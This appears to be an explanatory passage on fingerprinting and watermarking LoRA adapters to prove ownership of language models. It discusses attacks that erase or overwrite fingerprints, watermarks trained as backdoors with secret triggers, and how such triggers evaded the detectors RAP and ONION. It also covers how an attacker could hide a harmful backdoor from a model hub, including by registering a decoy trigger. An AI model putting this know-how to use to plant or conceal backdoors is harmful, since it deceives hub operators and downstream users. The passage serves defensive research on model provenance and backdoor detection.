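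An owner who reveals secret prompts to prove a theft also tells thieves what to remove. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports tests in which an attacker who knew half of the prompts could train a small adapter to erase the memorised replies. Fingerprints spread over eight separate parts kept more of their evidence than those spread over four. An owner should therefore reveal only a few prompts in each dispute.

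A thief can add their own mark to a stolen adapter instead of removing the owner's. Xu and colleagues found that a fingerprint still worked every time after they added another to the same model, so both the owner and the thief could pass an ownership test. The owner can respond by producing a version without the thief's mark, but the thief can't produce one without the owner's mark unless they have removed it.

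### Watermarks that look like backdoors

LoRAGuard and LoRA-FP rely on secret triggers, as backdoors do. Lv and colleagues trained one of their watermarks with an ordinary backdoor method on 1,500 examples, 20% of which contained the trigger.

A hub that scans for backdoors with a method like Lelle's could therefore flag an honest publisher's watermark. If the hub tried to repair the adapter, it might erase the owner's evidence. Lv and colleagues also report that two detectors of suspicious inputs, RAP and ONION, mostly missed their triggers. That helps an owner whose adapter has been stolen, but an attacker could use the same technique to get a harmful backdoor past a hub.

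SEAL has no trigger, so a scan of the adapter's behaviour should find nothing, but a scan of the weights might detect the watermark. Oh and colleagues describe the released file as indistinguishable from ordinary LoRA, but in their own measurements SEAL spreads the weight change more evenly over its singular values than ordinary LoRA does. A hub could mistake this for tampering, and a thief could use it to guess which adapters carry a mark.

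Hubs could ask publishers to register their triggers privately, and could then check that the model's responses to those triggers are harmless. This would spare honest publishers some false alarms, but an attacker could register one harmless trigger and hide another.
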